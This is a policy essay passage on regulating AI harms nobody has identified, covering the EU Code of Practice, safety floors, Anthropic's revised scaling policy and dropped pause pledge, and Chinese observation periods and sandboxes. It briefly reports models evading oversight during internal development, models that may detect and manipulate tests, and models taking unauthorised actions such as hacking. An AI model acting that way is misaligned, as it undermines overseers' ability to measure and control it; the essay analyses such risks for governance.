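The main example is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers of the most capable models can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in the Act in August 2026.

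Measure 2.1 of the chapter requires providers to always assess four named risks and to look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. To find others, providers must compile a list of "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic", working from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider outside research and evidence from their own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They then decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

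The word "could" sets a lower bar than "reasonably foreseeable", because a risk only has to be possible to go on the list. It then stays on the list only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. In cases of doubt, providers must also interpret the five types of risk in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which may restore the foreseeability limit.

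The Code's requirement for open-ended testing is also narrow, because the testing forms part of the analysis of each risk that the provider has already identified. Measure 3.2 requires such testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but a provider could satisfy this wording by looking only for surprising abilities related to cyberattacks and the other identified risks. If testers find something unrelated to those risks, it should go into the next round of risk identification.

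Measure 7.3 requires providers to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing how they searched for risks. The office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. Providers generally have to update it every six months for their most capable models, and a near miss can require an earlier update.

For the drug shortage, this duty would have applied before the model's release. The developer would have had to ask how the model could damage public health, and the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business users and poor coordination between AI systems. A careful team might have foreseen thousands of assistants placing the same order. But it could then have dropped the risk on the defensible legal ground that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities, since the shortage came from many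 copies of a model making the same choice and a much weaker model could have caused it. The regulator would still have had a record of the search and could have questioned it.

If the team had searched well and still never thought of the shortage, it would have complied. A regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the search rather than its result. It can ask who took part, what evidence they used and why they rejected particular risks, and compare one developer's list with another's. It can also use the Good–Turing estimate to measure how often the search was still finding new types of failure when the developer stopped.

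A company can easily treat a duty to search for unlisted risks as a paperwork exercise. It may have a reason to search badly, because a written record of a suspected risk could later help somebody sue it. Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the recitals contain no similar assurance about recording a suspected risk. A legislator who wants frank records could add one, provided it did not protect companies that found a danger and ignored it.

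The regulator also needs people who can recognise a poor search. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting complained that in the AI Office "it is nobody's job" to follow the newest developments in AI and consider what they mean for the office's work. They asked for a foresight unit and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, so a search duty has to work alongside other rules. The firm that built the pharmacies' ordering assistant would probably not be among them, so it would have to be covered by a duty of care. The search duty can make that duty of care stricter, because once leading developers have to search for risks and publish some of what they find, a court can more easily treat those risks as foreseeable for everyone else. Closed lists remain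 the best choice for bans and heavy penalties, since people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids.

### Prevention or redress

Some critics think that improving risk management rules is the wrong way to govern generative AI. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management suits older software, whose behaviour engineers could specify precisely. Generative models adapt continually and produce endless variety, and people use them within organisations and markets that nobody fully understands either. Companies and regulators therefore cannot foresee every outcome, and rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody has foreseen. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and proposes that the law set rules for particular uses and arrange redress for people who are harmed, perhaps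 through insurance, without discouraging companies from developing and competing.

Howell's central claim is true almost by definition, but it implies less than the report suggests, because a measure aimed at one danger can also prevent another. If the law had required every pharmacy to keep a month's stock of essential medicines, many of the 60 patients might have survived, even if legislators had been thinking only of strikes and floods.

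The stock rule also supports Howell's preference for rules about particular uses, because people who know pharmacies know what patients cannot do without. But such rules help only with uses that someone has already regulated, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models.

Redress has more serious limits, because it cannot bring back the patients and there may be no insurer to pay their families. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in a standard test of whether insurers can cover a risk, and it has difficulty meeting five more.

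Kaminski agrees with much of Howell's diagnosis, including that risk regulation copes better with known unknowns than with unknown unknowns. Kaminski adds that risk regulation gives more weight to harms that can be quantified, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Risk regulation also often leaves victims without compensation, and so without the lawsuits from which regulators would learn about harms they had missed.

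But Kaminski is much less willing than Howell to assume that people should use the technology while society learns. Risk regulation usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. American law already takes a stricter approach to new medicines and nuclear reactors, which stay off the market until a regulator considers them safe enough. Uncertainty about their safety then delays the products instead of endangering the public. But people also wait longer for useful products, and a licence is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Each ordering assistant would probably have passed if tested alone, because the shortage appeared only when thousands of them acted together.

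Kolt and colleagues also start from AI's unpredictability but conclude that regulators should act earlier. They compare AI failures with epidemics, in which closing a border helps most at the start, when officials know least. They therefore want regulators to accept weaker evidence, to have the means to act at scale, and to adjust their rules as they learn.

Kolt and colleagues' economic argument depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a fault does 100,000 euros of damage in its first week, and restricting the system would prevent the damage at a cost of 1 million euros a week. If the damage stays the same each week, waiting ten weeks costs 1 million euros and restricting the system for ten weeks costs 10 million, so waiting is cheaper. If the damage doubles every week, waiting ten weeks costs about 102 million, roughly ten times as much as restriction. They therefore reserve the strongest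 precautions for systems with many connections to others, through which a failure could spread quickly.

This is a good answer to the common complaint that precaution costs more than it saves, at least for harms that multiply. But a regulator has to judge whether a harm will multiply before the evidence is complete, and Kolt and colleagues leave the practical thresholds to future work. Early action also requires some sign of trouble. In their example, a regulator tightens safety standards after interim red-teaming results reveal dangerous capabilities. The pharmacies would have had no such sign before the morning of the orders, and the wholesalers ran out within hours.

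## Setting the safety floor

Protection against a harm that unfolds within hours has to be in place before it starts. A safety floor provides this protection by setting one of four things: the uses or outcomes the law allows, the abilities a system may have, how far the system can reach, or how much spare capacity surrounds it. Some floors protect only against dangers that someone has already described, while others work whatever the cause.

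### Four kinds of floor

The most familiar kind of floor forbids a specific use, as the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps does, but legislators have to think of the use first. A regulator can instead rule out an outcome, whatever causes it. As a guideline, Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial risk intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, whether from a gas leak or a faulty robot. But someone has to estimate that chance, and if nobody has thought of the cause, the first evidence of a breach may be the deaths.

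A capability limit applies once a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone intends to do it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that early signs of this ability, together with the Hugging Face incident, had already contributed to a two-week pause in part of its training.

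A capability limit covers attackers, motives and targets that nobody has imagined, but only for abilities that people already recognise as dangerous. It would not have helped with the drug shortage, because the ability to order medicine does not seem dangerous.

Containment limits what a system can reach, and human control limits what it can do without a person's approval. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that a model or attacker who takes over one program can't reach the internet through that program alone. This protection doesn't depend on why a model or attacker tries to get past the barrier. A daily cap on what each pharmacy assistant could order without a pharmacist's approval would also have slowed the drug shortage, whatever caused it. But containment depends on the barrier being where people think it is, and Anthropic's four incidents began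 with a mistake about where it was.

Governments have agreed on few international safety floors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, finds that countries have no common red lines for AI, though it cites an agreement between the Chinese and US leaders that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

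Spare capacity includes safety margins, reserves and independent backups. International banking standards require banks to hold top-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and this capital can absorb losses from any source. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep backups and to restore data on systems separated from the originals. The AI Act is weaker on this point because its Article 15 mentions backups only as one way to make a high-risk system robust.

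Spare capacity is the safety floor that requires the least knowledge, because a regulator needs to know only what people can't do without. But it costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Containment and spare capacity still offer the best protection against harms that nobody has identified, while bans and capability limits are better suited to grave dangers that people can already describe.

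### Weng's design

Weng combines capability limits, containment and spare capacity in a design meant to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. The design's three main parts are moving thresholds, worst-case planning, and backups that differ from one another.

Weng defines a safety threshold as the furthest point in a system's development at which people can still control its risks. Developers would keep adjusting the threshold based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and its past incidents. A delivery robot, for instance, might be allowed 15 km/h on a dry pavement but only 5 km/h on ice or after a series of near misses. The developer would have to explain each adjustment to outside reviewers, show users the current safety level in real time, and compensate users if the change made the system less safe or less useful.

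Weng wants designers to plan for the worst case by assuming that humans will lose control of the system, however unlikely that seems. Designers would monitor the system's underlying decision logic as well as its outputs, and build in an ethical check that the system cannot bypass. Critical systems would also have a physical cut-off, like a circuit breaker, that works independently of the software.

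Weng adds institutions to support these measures:

- Regulators would grade systems by ability. Models that write code on their own would count as high-risk and face a monthly audit of their reasoning.
- Owners of robots that can act physically would pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage the robot could do.
- Any region that detected an extreme risk could force a freeze on particular functions of similar systems worldwide until experts had assessed them.
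- Developers would remain responsible for extreme harm for life.

Some of these measures are practical now. Engineers know how to build a physical cut-off, and governments already demand deposits from mining companies. But nobody knows how to build an ethical check that capable models and clever attackers can't get around, and reasoning becomes harder to audit as models show less of it. Almost every general-purpose model now writes code, so the high-risk class would include nearly all of them. The worldwide freeze would need a treaty, and the World Internet Conference report finds no international mechanism that could quickly halt dangerous research.

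A regulator that treats the worst case as certain also has no way to decide when to stop spending, because someone can always imagine a worse one. The idea works better as a planning exercise in which designers assume that every preventive measure has failed and ask what would still limit the damage.

The backups are the strongest part of the design. Weng would require a city that runs on advanced AI to keep a simple offline version that can still supply water and electricity. A medical chatbot would have to pass a set share of its answers to a doctor, and surgeons would prepare several emergency plans before each robotic operation. For each possible point of failure, developers would have to offer at least three backups based on very different techniques, which Weng compares to a climber carrying ropes made of different materials. An outside tester would choose the best combination of backups.

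A simple formula from reliability engineering explains why the differences matter. Suppose each of three backups fails with probability $q$ when needed, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures has a cause that disables all three at once. The chance of losing all three is then roughly

$$P \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^3$$

If three backups each fail 1% of the time and share no causes of failure, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in a thousand. A fourth backup with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all four about one time in a thousand.

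Developers can't remove shared causes of failure just by giving the work to separate teams. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. The overlap may be greater with AI. Kolt and colleagues note that one kind of attack can work on many systems built on the same model, and even on different models with similar designs. If three companies license the same model, backups from all three may therefore give little more protection than a backup from one.

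Weng also wants people to remain as a backup. Some factory steps would still require a worker, and diagnosis would always include a doctor, so that people don't lose the skills. This is one of the few safety floors that could protect against a slow loss nobody has noticed, although deciding which skills to preserve would be hard.

### Fixed and movable thresholds

Weng argues that a fixed threshold will either hold a technology back unnecessarily or stop protecting people when conditions change. Anthropic's experience supports both points. Its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks originally required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because it decided that the level of ability it had first set did not justify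 the safeguards. A model that reached that level would now prompt further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them.

Other thresholds became hard to apply. Explaining the 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The tests therefore no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

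A movable threshold avoids these problems but is easier to weaken. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the next threshold for automated AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The February 2026 version replaced it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the company had previously used this as its working definition of a higher threshold. Anthropic no longer promises, as it had for the lower threshold, to make a positive case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

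The company may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer moved a threshold because it had learned something or because it was about to cross the threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing each change, which helps. Its policy page (2026) lists five versions that took effect between February and July 2026.

Weng's duties would discourage a bad adjustment but not prevent it. Outside reviewers would hear the reasons for a change but could not block it. Only users would receive compensation, so a pedestrian knocked down by the delivery robot would get nothing under this rule.

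Two changes would make a movable threshold safer. Developers could be allowed to tighten it immediately but required to get an independent body's approval before loosening it. Legislators could also fix the level of harm they will tolerate and let only the technical settings change. The robot's speed limit could then change every hour while the acceptable risk to pedestrians stayed the same.

### Choosing the level

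A regulator still has to decide how strict the floor should be, usually without knowing how dangerous the technology is. One method that needs no probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret here means the difference between the result of a choice and the best result any choice could have produced in the same circumstances. The regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

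Suppose a regulator is choosing between no safety floor, a moderate one and a strict one for a technology whose harms may turn out to be mild or severe. The payoffs below are net benefits to society, in arbitrary units.

| Floor | Payoff if mild | Payoff if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | −400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Moderate | 80 | −50 | 20 | 50 | **50** |
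| Strict | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

If the technology is mild, the best choice is no floor, with a payoff of 100. A strict floor gives only 30, so its regret is 70. If the technology is severe, the best choice is the strict floor, with a payoff of 0, and the regret from having no floor is 400. The moderate floor is never the best choice in either case, but its regret never exceeds 50, so it minimizes the maximum regret.

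A more cautious regulator might look only at the worst payoff for each option and choose the strict floor. Minimax regret also counts the benefits people lose if the technology turns out to be mild.

The regulator can check the result by calculating which probabilities would justify it. If $p$ is the chance that the technology is severe, the expected payoffs are $100-500p$ with no floor, $80-130p$ with a moderate floor and $30-30p$ with a strict one. The moderate floor gives the highest expected payoff whenever $p$ is between about 5% and 50%, so people whose estimates differ widely within that range could still agree on it.

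Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option wins under this method, a flaw that lobbyists could exploit. A reckless crash programme, for example, might have a payoff of 500 if the technology is mild and −2,000 if it is severe. Adding it to the table raises the best mild payoff from 100 to 500, which increases the other options' regrets in that column. The largest regrets become 400 for no floor, 420 for the moderate floor, 470 for the strict floor and 2,000 for the crash programme. Having no floor now wins, although the three original options have not changed. A regulator should therefore include only options that it would seriously consider.

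A more basic limit is that the table contains only outcomes somebody has imagined, so it leaves out unidentified harms. Suppose the missing column were an unforeseen disaster, with payoffs of −1,000 for no floor, −600 for the moderate floor and −100 for the strict floor. The largest regrets would then be 900, 500 and 70, which would favor the strict floor. If the missing column were instead an unforeseen benefit, such as a medical breakthrough, with payoffs of 1,000, 500 and 100, the largest regrets would be 400, 500 and 900, which would favor having no floor.

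Minimax regret can help a regulator decide how strictly to treat the dangers it can describe, but no calculation can include dangers that nobody has thought of. Protection against those has to come from safety floors that apply whatever the cause of harm. For example, a cap on how many people a system can affect limits the loss from any danger, including unidentified ones.

### The precautionary principle

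Many environmental laws deal with uncertainty through the precautionary principle, which supports action before anyone has proved that a harm will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which more than 170 countries adopted, contains a mild version: where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires people to prove that a risky activity is safe before they start it. Kolt and colleagues suggest this might mean firm technical guarantees of safety for AI. No developer of an advanced general-purpose model can give such guarantees today.

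The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions carry risks of their own, so the strong version forbids the precaution as well as the activity. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who delays a new drug to protect patients from side effects also withholds it from patients it would have saved. People overlook this because they notice some risks more than others. In the table above, the strict floor gives up 70 units of benefit if the technology is mild, and if the technology is a diagnostic system, some of that benefit may be lives saved.

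This is a decisive objection to applying the strong version everywhere. But Sunstein kept a narrower principle, that regulators should take extra precautions against catastrophic or irreversible harms while still considering what the precautions cost. Society can recover and learn from most mistakes, but not from those that leave nobody able to correct them. Kolt and colleagues' version covers only failures that spread fast, so it would miss a slow, permanent loss of some human ability, which Sunstein's could include.

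Both versions are open to dispute. Every death is irreversible, so "irreversible" has to mean something narrower, such as a loss that society as a whole cannot recover from. Holding back a system can also risk catastrophe, just as releasing it can, because the system might have helped to stop a pandemic.

Nobody can show that a harm would be catastrophic if nobody has identified it. A regulator can still judge how serious a failure might be from how many people would depend on the system, how quickly a failure could spread, and whether those people could manage without it. A homework helper that a school can drop next week would need little precaution. Software that runs a national electricity grid would need a lot, even if nobody could name a particular way for it to fail.

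### How a floor fails

A company can meet a safety floor without making anyone safer. Under Weng's rule, a doctor who has to check one in every hundred chatbot answers could approve those answers without reading them, and the records would still show full compliance. Company policies have the same weakness. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has an outside party check the company's compliance about once a year, but the check covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

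Exemptions can leave the most dangerous activity uncovered by a safety floor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, applies its risk process to models released to the public. It covers risks from models evading oversight during internal use, but only in some cases. Yet the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose during development. OpenAI has since adopted separate controls for its internal work, but it did so voluntarily.

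A company bound by a safety floor may also influence the measurement that triggers it. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to costly safeguards or even a pause. The 2026 policy weakens that incentive but leaves many of the judgements with the company. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough. Models could distort the measurements too, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that they may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

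### The withdrawn pause commitment

A company can also withdraw a floor that it set for itself. In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

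Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed thresholds made it hard to persuade others to act, that governments had become more interested in growth than in safety, and that one company could not provide some of the safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

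Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to delay development in two situations involving models that can dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet done so. In both situations, waiting would not put it behind a less careful rival.

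In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. But the old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that it always had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

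Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They think it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honour, and they welcome the regular risk reports that came with the new policy. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. Both their support and their concerns are reasonable, but a safety floor has to hold whatever the benefits of a system, including keeping up with competitors. The pause commitment had never fully met that standard because it had an escape clause.

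Anthropic's conduct since then has been better than the critics predicted. It replaced some commitments with non-binding public goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of them, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. In late November, it also delayed a new model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had limited employees' use of the model because, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

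A company can pause without having promised to, but the public can't count on such a pause, since the company controls its timing, as Anthropic did when it stopped and will when it starts again.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes legislation that would control the pace of AI development and prevent AI from improving itself without limit, though he still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving a federal standards centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

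A law would remove much of a company's competitive reason to drop its safety floor, because its domestic rivals would have to obey the same law. The law would not bind developers in other countries, however, and Amodei argues against a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

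## Leaving room for development

Even with minimum safety limits in place, a regulator has to decide how much freedom to give a technology whose effects are unclear, and for how long. China has had an explicit policy of leaving such room since the mid-2010s, and it has sometimes allowed too much freedom and sometimes too little. Economists have modelled how fast people should adopt a risky technology. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people find out about harm.

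### Inclusive and prudent regulation in practice

Article 55 requires Chinese officials to leave new industries ample room to develop but doesn't specify how. Liu Quan's (2022) law article on "inclusive and prudent" regulation, *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, describes how they have tried to do this.

Chinese regulators leave room for development mainly through the *observation period*, a fixed time in which they watch a new activity before writing detailed rules for it. In 2019, China's central government told its departments to set one for any new business whose direction they could not yet judge. The departments had to deal with problems as they arose, and local authorities chose the length of the period. The business regulator in Jilin province had already offered new kinds of firms one to two years in 2018, and Laoshan, a district of Qingdao, adopted the same range in 2020. Many local rules exclude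 from the observation period activities that are illegal or that threaten public safety, life or health.

Liu argues that officials should end an observation period early and start regulating if they come to understand the business and its risks, or if the business reaches a minimum safety limit. The second condition works only if somebody has already set that limit and is measuring how close the business is to it.

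Officials also use trials and tolerate some mistakes. In 2021, for example, Shanxi province published a list of 81 kinds of penalty that market regulators could waive. Courts have sometimes been lenient as well. The city of Jinan fined a driver without a taxi licence 20,000 yuan for carrying passengers booked through an app. The appeal court agreed that this broke the rules but ruled against the fine, partly because such services met a public need.

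Tolerance also extends to officials, who may escape blame for honest mistakes made while experimenting. Liu thinks they need this protection because some would rather regulate too strictly than be accused later of being too lenient. The business regulation punishes officials only for burdening firms, but these officials seem to fear blame after a disaster more than that punishment.

Liu credits this approach with helping Chinese internet companies grow. When the messaging app WeChat raised worries about payments and online speech, the authorities decided to watch first and regulate later. Liu's claim is plausible, but Liu does not compare this growth with what would have happened under stricter rules.

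Liu also admits there is hardly any objective way to tell whether officials have left "ample" room. The article instead proposes a four-step assessment: officials would state their purpose, choose measures that serve it, pick the least burdensome of the equally effective ones, and compare costs with benefits. This would make them explain their decisions, but the last step requires an estimate of the harm avoided, which nobody has when the harm is unidentified.

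### Peer-to-peer lending and coin offerings

Peer-to-peer lending websites match savers with strangers who want to borrow. China's first, PPDai, opened in 2007. In the early years of online finance, many businesses needed no licence and some did not have to register. Liu describes how lending sites multiplied and some were used for fraud, until a wave of them collapsed in 2018. In August 2020 Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, said that savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, or about 115 billion dollars. China had about 5,000 of these sites at the peak and none by the end of 2020.

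Liu treats this as a case of too much tolerance and too little prudence, which is fair but incomplete. The authorities had clear evidence of danger by December 2015, when police moved against Ezubao, a lending site that had taken about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people. In August 2016 the government issued national rules, including a limit on how much one person could borrow through a site. This was two years before the collapse, but savers had already handed over their money.

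A standard observation period would not have helped, because two years from 2007 would have ended in 2009, when the business was tiny and looked harmless. A limit on size would have worked better. If full supervision had begun automatically once the sites together held 10 billion yuan of savers' money, it would have started years before the collapse, whatever officials thought of the business at the time.

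Liu's example of the opposite failure is the ban on initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling new digital tokens. In September 2017 the central bank and six other bodies ordered all such offerings to stop immediately. Liu doubts that a total ban was the best choice, because Germany, the United States, Singapore and Australia instead regulated tokens according to the rights they gave buyers.

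This case is weaker than the lending one. It shows that China had alternatives, but not that the ban did more harm than good, and many investors in other countries lost money to fraudulent offerings. The harm from a ban is also much harder to see than those losses, since nobody can count the companies that never started. Prof serious makes a similar point about regulation in general, whose hidden harms include applications that nobody develops and investment that goes elsewhere. A regulator who learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to become too strict.

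Ride-hailing was regulated too loosely at first and then too strictly. Initially, anyone with a car and a driving licence could sign up, and the companies fought a destructive price war. From 2016 the platform, the driver and the car each needed a permit, and some cities added conditions on drivers' education and place of registration, or on the size of a car's engine. Liu reports that many cars continued to operate illegally. Strict rules may be hard to enforce if they are introduced after millions of people have come to rely on a service.

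### Delayed rules, sandboxes, limited release and safe harbours

Delaying the rules is the simplest way to leave room for development. It costs firms nothing and lets a regulator see how people use a technology. But it doesn't limit how far the technology spreads in the meantime, so safety depends on someone noticing trouble.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial, limited in time and scale, in which some rules are relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016. Applicants had to show that their product was genuinely new, would benefit consumers, needed the sandbox and was ready to test. The authority accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants and agreed limits case by case, such as a cap on the number of customers.

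The EU's AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up an AI sandbox. This year's amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company enters a sandbox by agreeing a plan with the authority, which can suspend the trial if a serious risk cannot be reduced. The company faces no fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to other people. When the company leaves, it gets a report it can use to show compliance. The Act sets no general limit on the number of users. Certain tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox can last six months and be extended once for up to six more, and people must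 be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

There is some evidence on sandboxes' results, but it mostly concerns business success. The British authority reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in its first group continued towards a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms outside. Neither figure measures how often a sandbox caught a dangerous product, and a product that harmed its customers slowly could count as a success on both.

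Chinese figures have the same gap. Xu (2026), in *Experimentalist Governance*, reports that ten Chinese cities and regions had put 93 financial technology projects into sandboxes by June 2021, but does not say how many turned out to be harmful. Xu also warns that trials can give a biased picture. Large companies are more likely to take part than small ones, participants may hide problems to get to market sooner, and an AI system may change so quickly that the results no longer apply.

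Limited release puts a product on the market but restricts who can use it, where and how. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two car models that can drive themselves in certain conditions while a driver stays ready to take over. Arcfox could operate its model only on specified roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h, and Changan only on specified roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h in heavy traffic. These limits reduce the damage from any fault, including one nobody has thought of.

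A safe harbour protects a company from punishment if it meets conditions set in advance. Xu proposes three conditions for AI trials. The company would file a detailed risk assessment beforehand, carry out the safety measures it promised, and report its progress regularly while an outside body supervised it. It would still be liable for serious harm it caused deliberately or through gross negligence. These conditions encourage openness, but the company can only describe the possible harms it knows about. A safe harbour also does not limit the harm itself, so it works best inside a sandbox or a limited release.

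Limited release has the clearest advantage for harms that nobody has identified, because the limit protects people even when the regulator learns nothing. Delayed rules are suitable where a failure would be small and people could easily stop using the product.

### What a limited trial is worth

Suppose a regulator has to choose between releasing an AI system fully and trying it out first. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful. Full release yields a benefit of 10 now. Later it yields 100 more if the system is harmless, or a loss of 200 if it is harmful, because by then nobody can withdraw it. The expected value of full release is:

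$$10 + 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 50$$

A limited trial yields only 4 now. If the trial reveals harm, the regulator blocks the system and the later payoff is zero. Otherwise full release follows. If the trial detects a harmful system with probability $d$, its expected value is:

$$4 + 0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times (1-d) \times 200 = 44 + 40d$$

A trial is worth 84 if it always detects harm and 44 if it never does, so it beats full release if it detects harm more than 15% of the time.

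The 20% is only an assumption, so the regulator should see what happens when it changes.

| Chance of harm | Full release | Trial that always detects harm | Trial that never does | Detection rate needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 107 | 103 | 101 | Trial never pays |
| 5% | 95 | 99 | 89 | 60% |
| 10% | 80 | 94 | 74 | 30% |
| 20% | 50 | 84 | 44 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 74 | 14 | 10% |

The trial always gives up 6 in early benefits, and prevents a loss of 200 only if the system is harmful and the trial reveals it. If the chance of harm is below 3%, even a perfect trial gives up more than the expected loss it prevents. But if the loss were 2,000, a trial would be worthwhile at a 1% chance of harm as long as it detected harm more than 30% of the time.

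The trial is less valuable if the regulator can withdraw the system later. If the regulator could always act in time to avoid half of the loss of 200, the trial would need to detect harm 30% of the time, instead of 15%, to be worth running.

A regulator doesn't know the likelihood or detection rate of a harm that nobody has identified, but it can still ask whether a trial is big and long enough to reveal much. Xu reports that self-driving cars in Hangzhou's test area had covered nearly 2.5 million kilometres. A car that killed someone every 50 million kilometres would be more than twice as deadly as the average American driver, but a trial of 2.5 million kilometres would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a single death. Near misses and minor crashes would reveal more, so there is good reason to record them.

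The choice of participants also matters. A trial in 100 pharmacies scattered across the country would not have revealed the drug shortage in the earlier example, because their orders would hardly have affected the wholesalers. A trial of the same size in every pharmacy in one region with its own wholesaler might have revealed it.

### Why the economic models disagree about speed

Environmental economists have long argued that it can be worth waiting for information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness area that nobody could restore afterwards. Keeping the land wild has extra value because people may later learn that it is worth more than they thought. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent, even if the decision-maker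 is not averse to risk.

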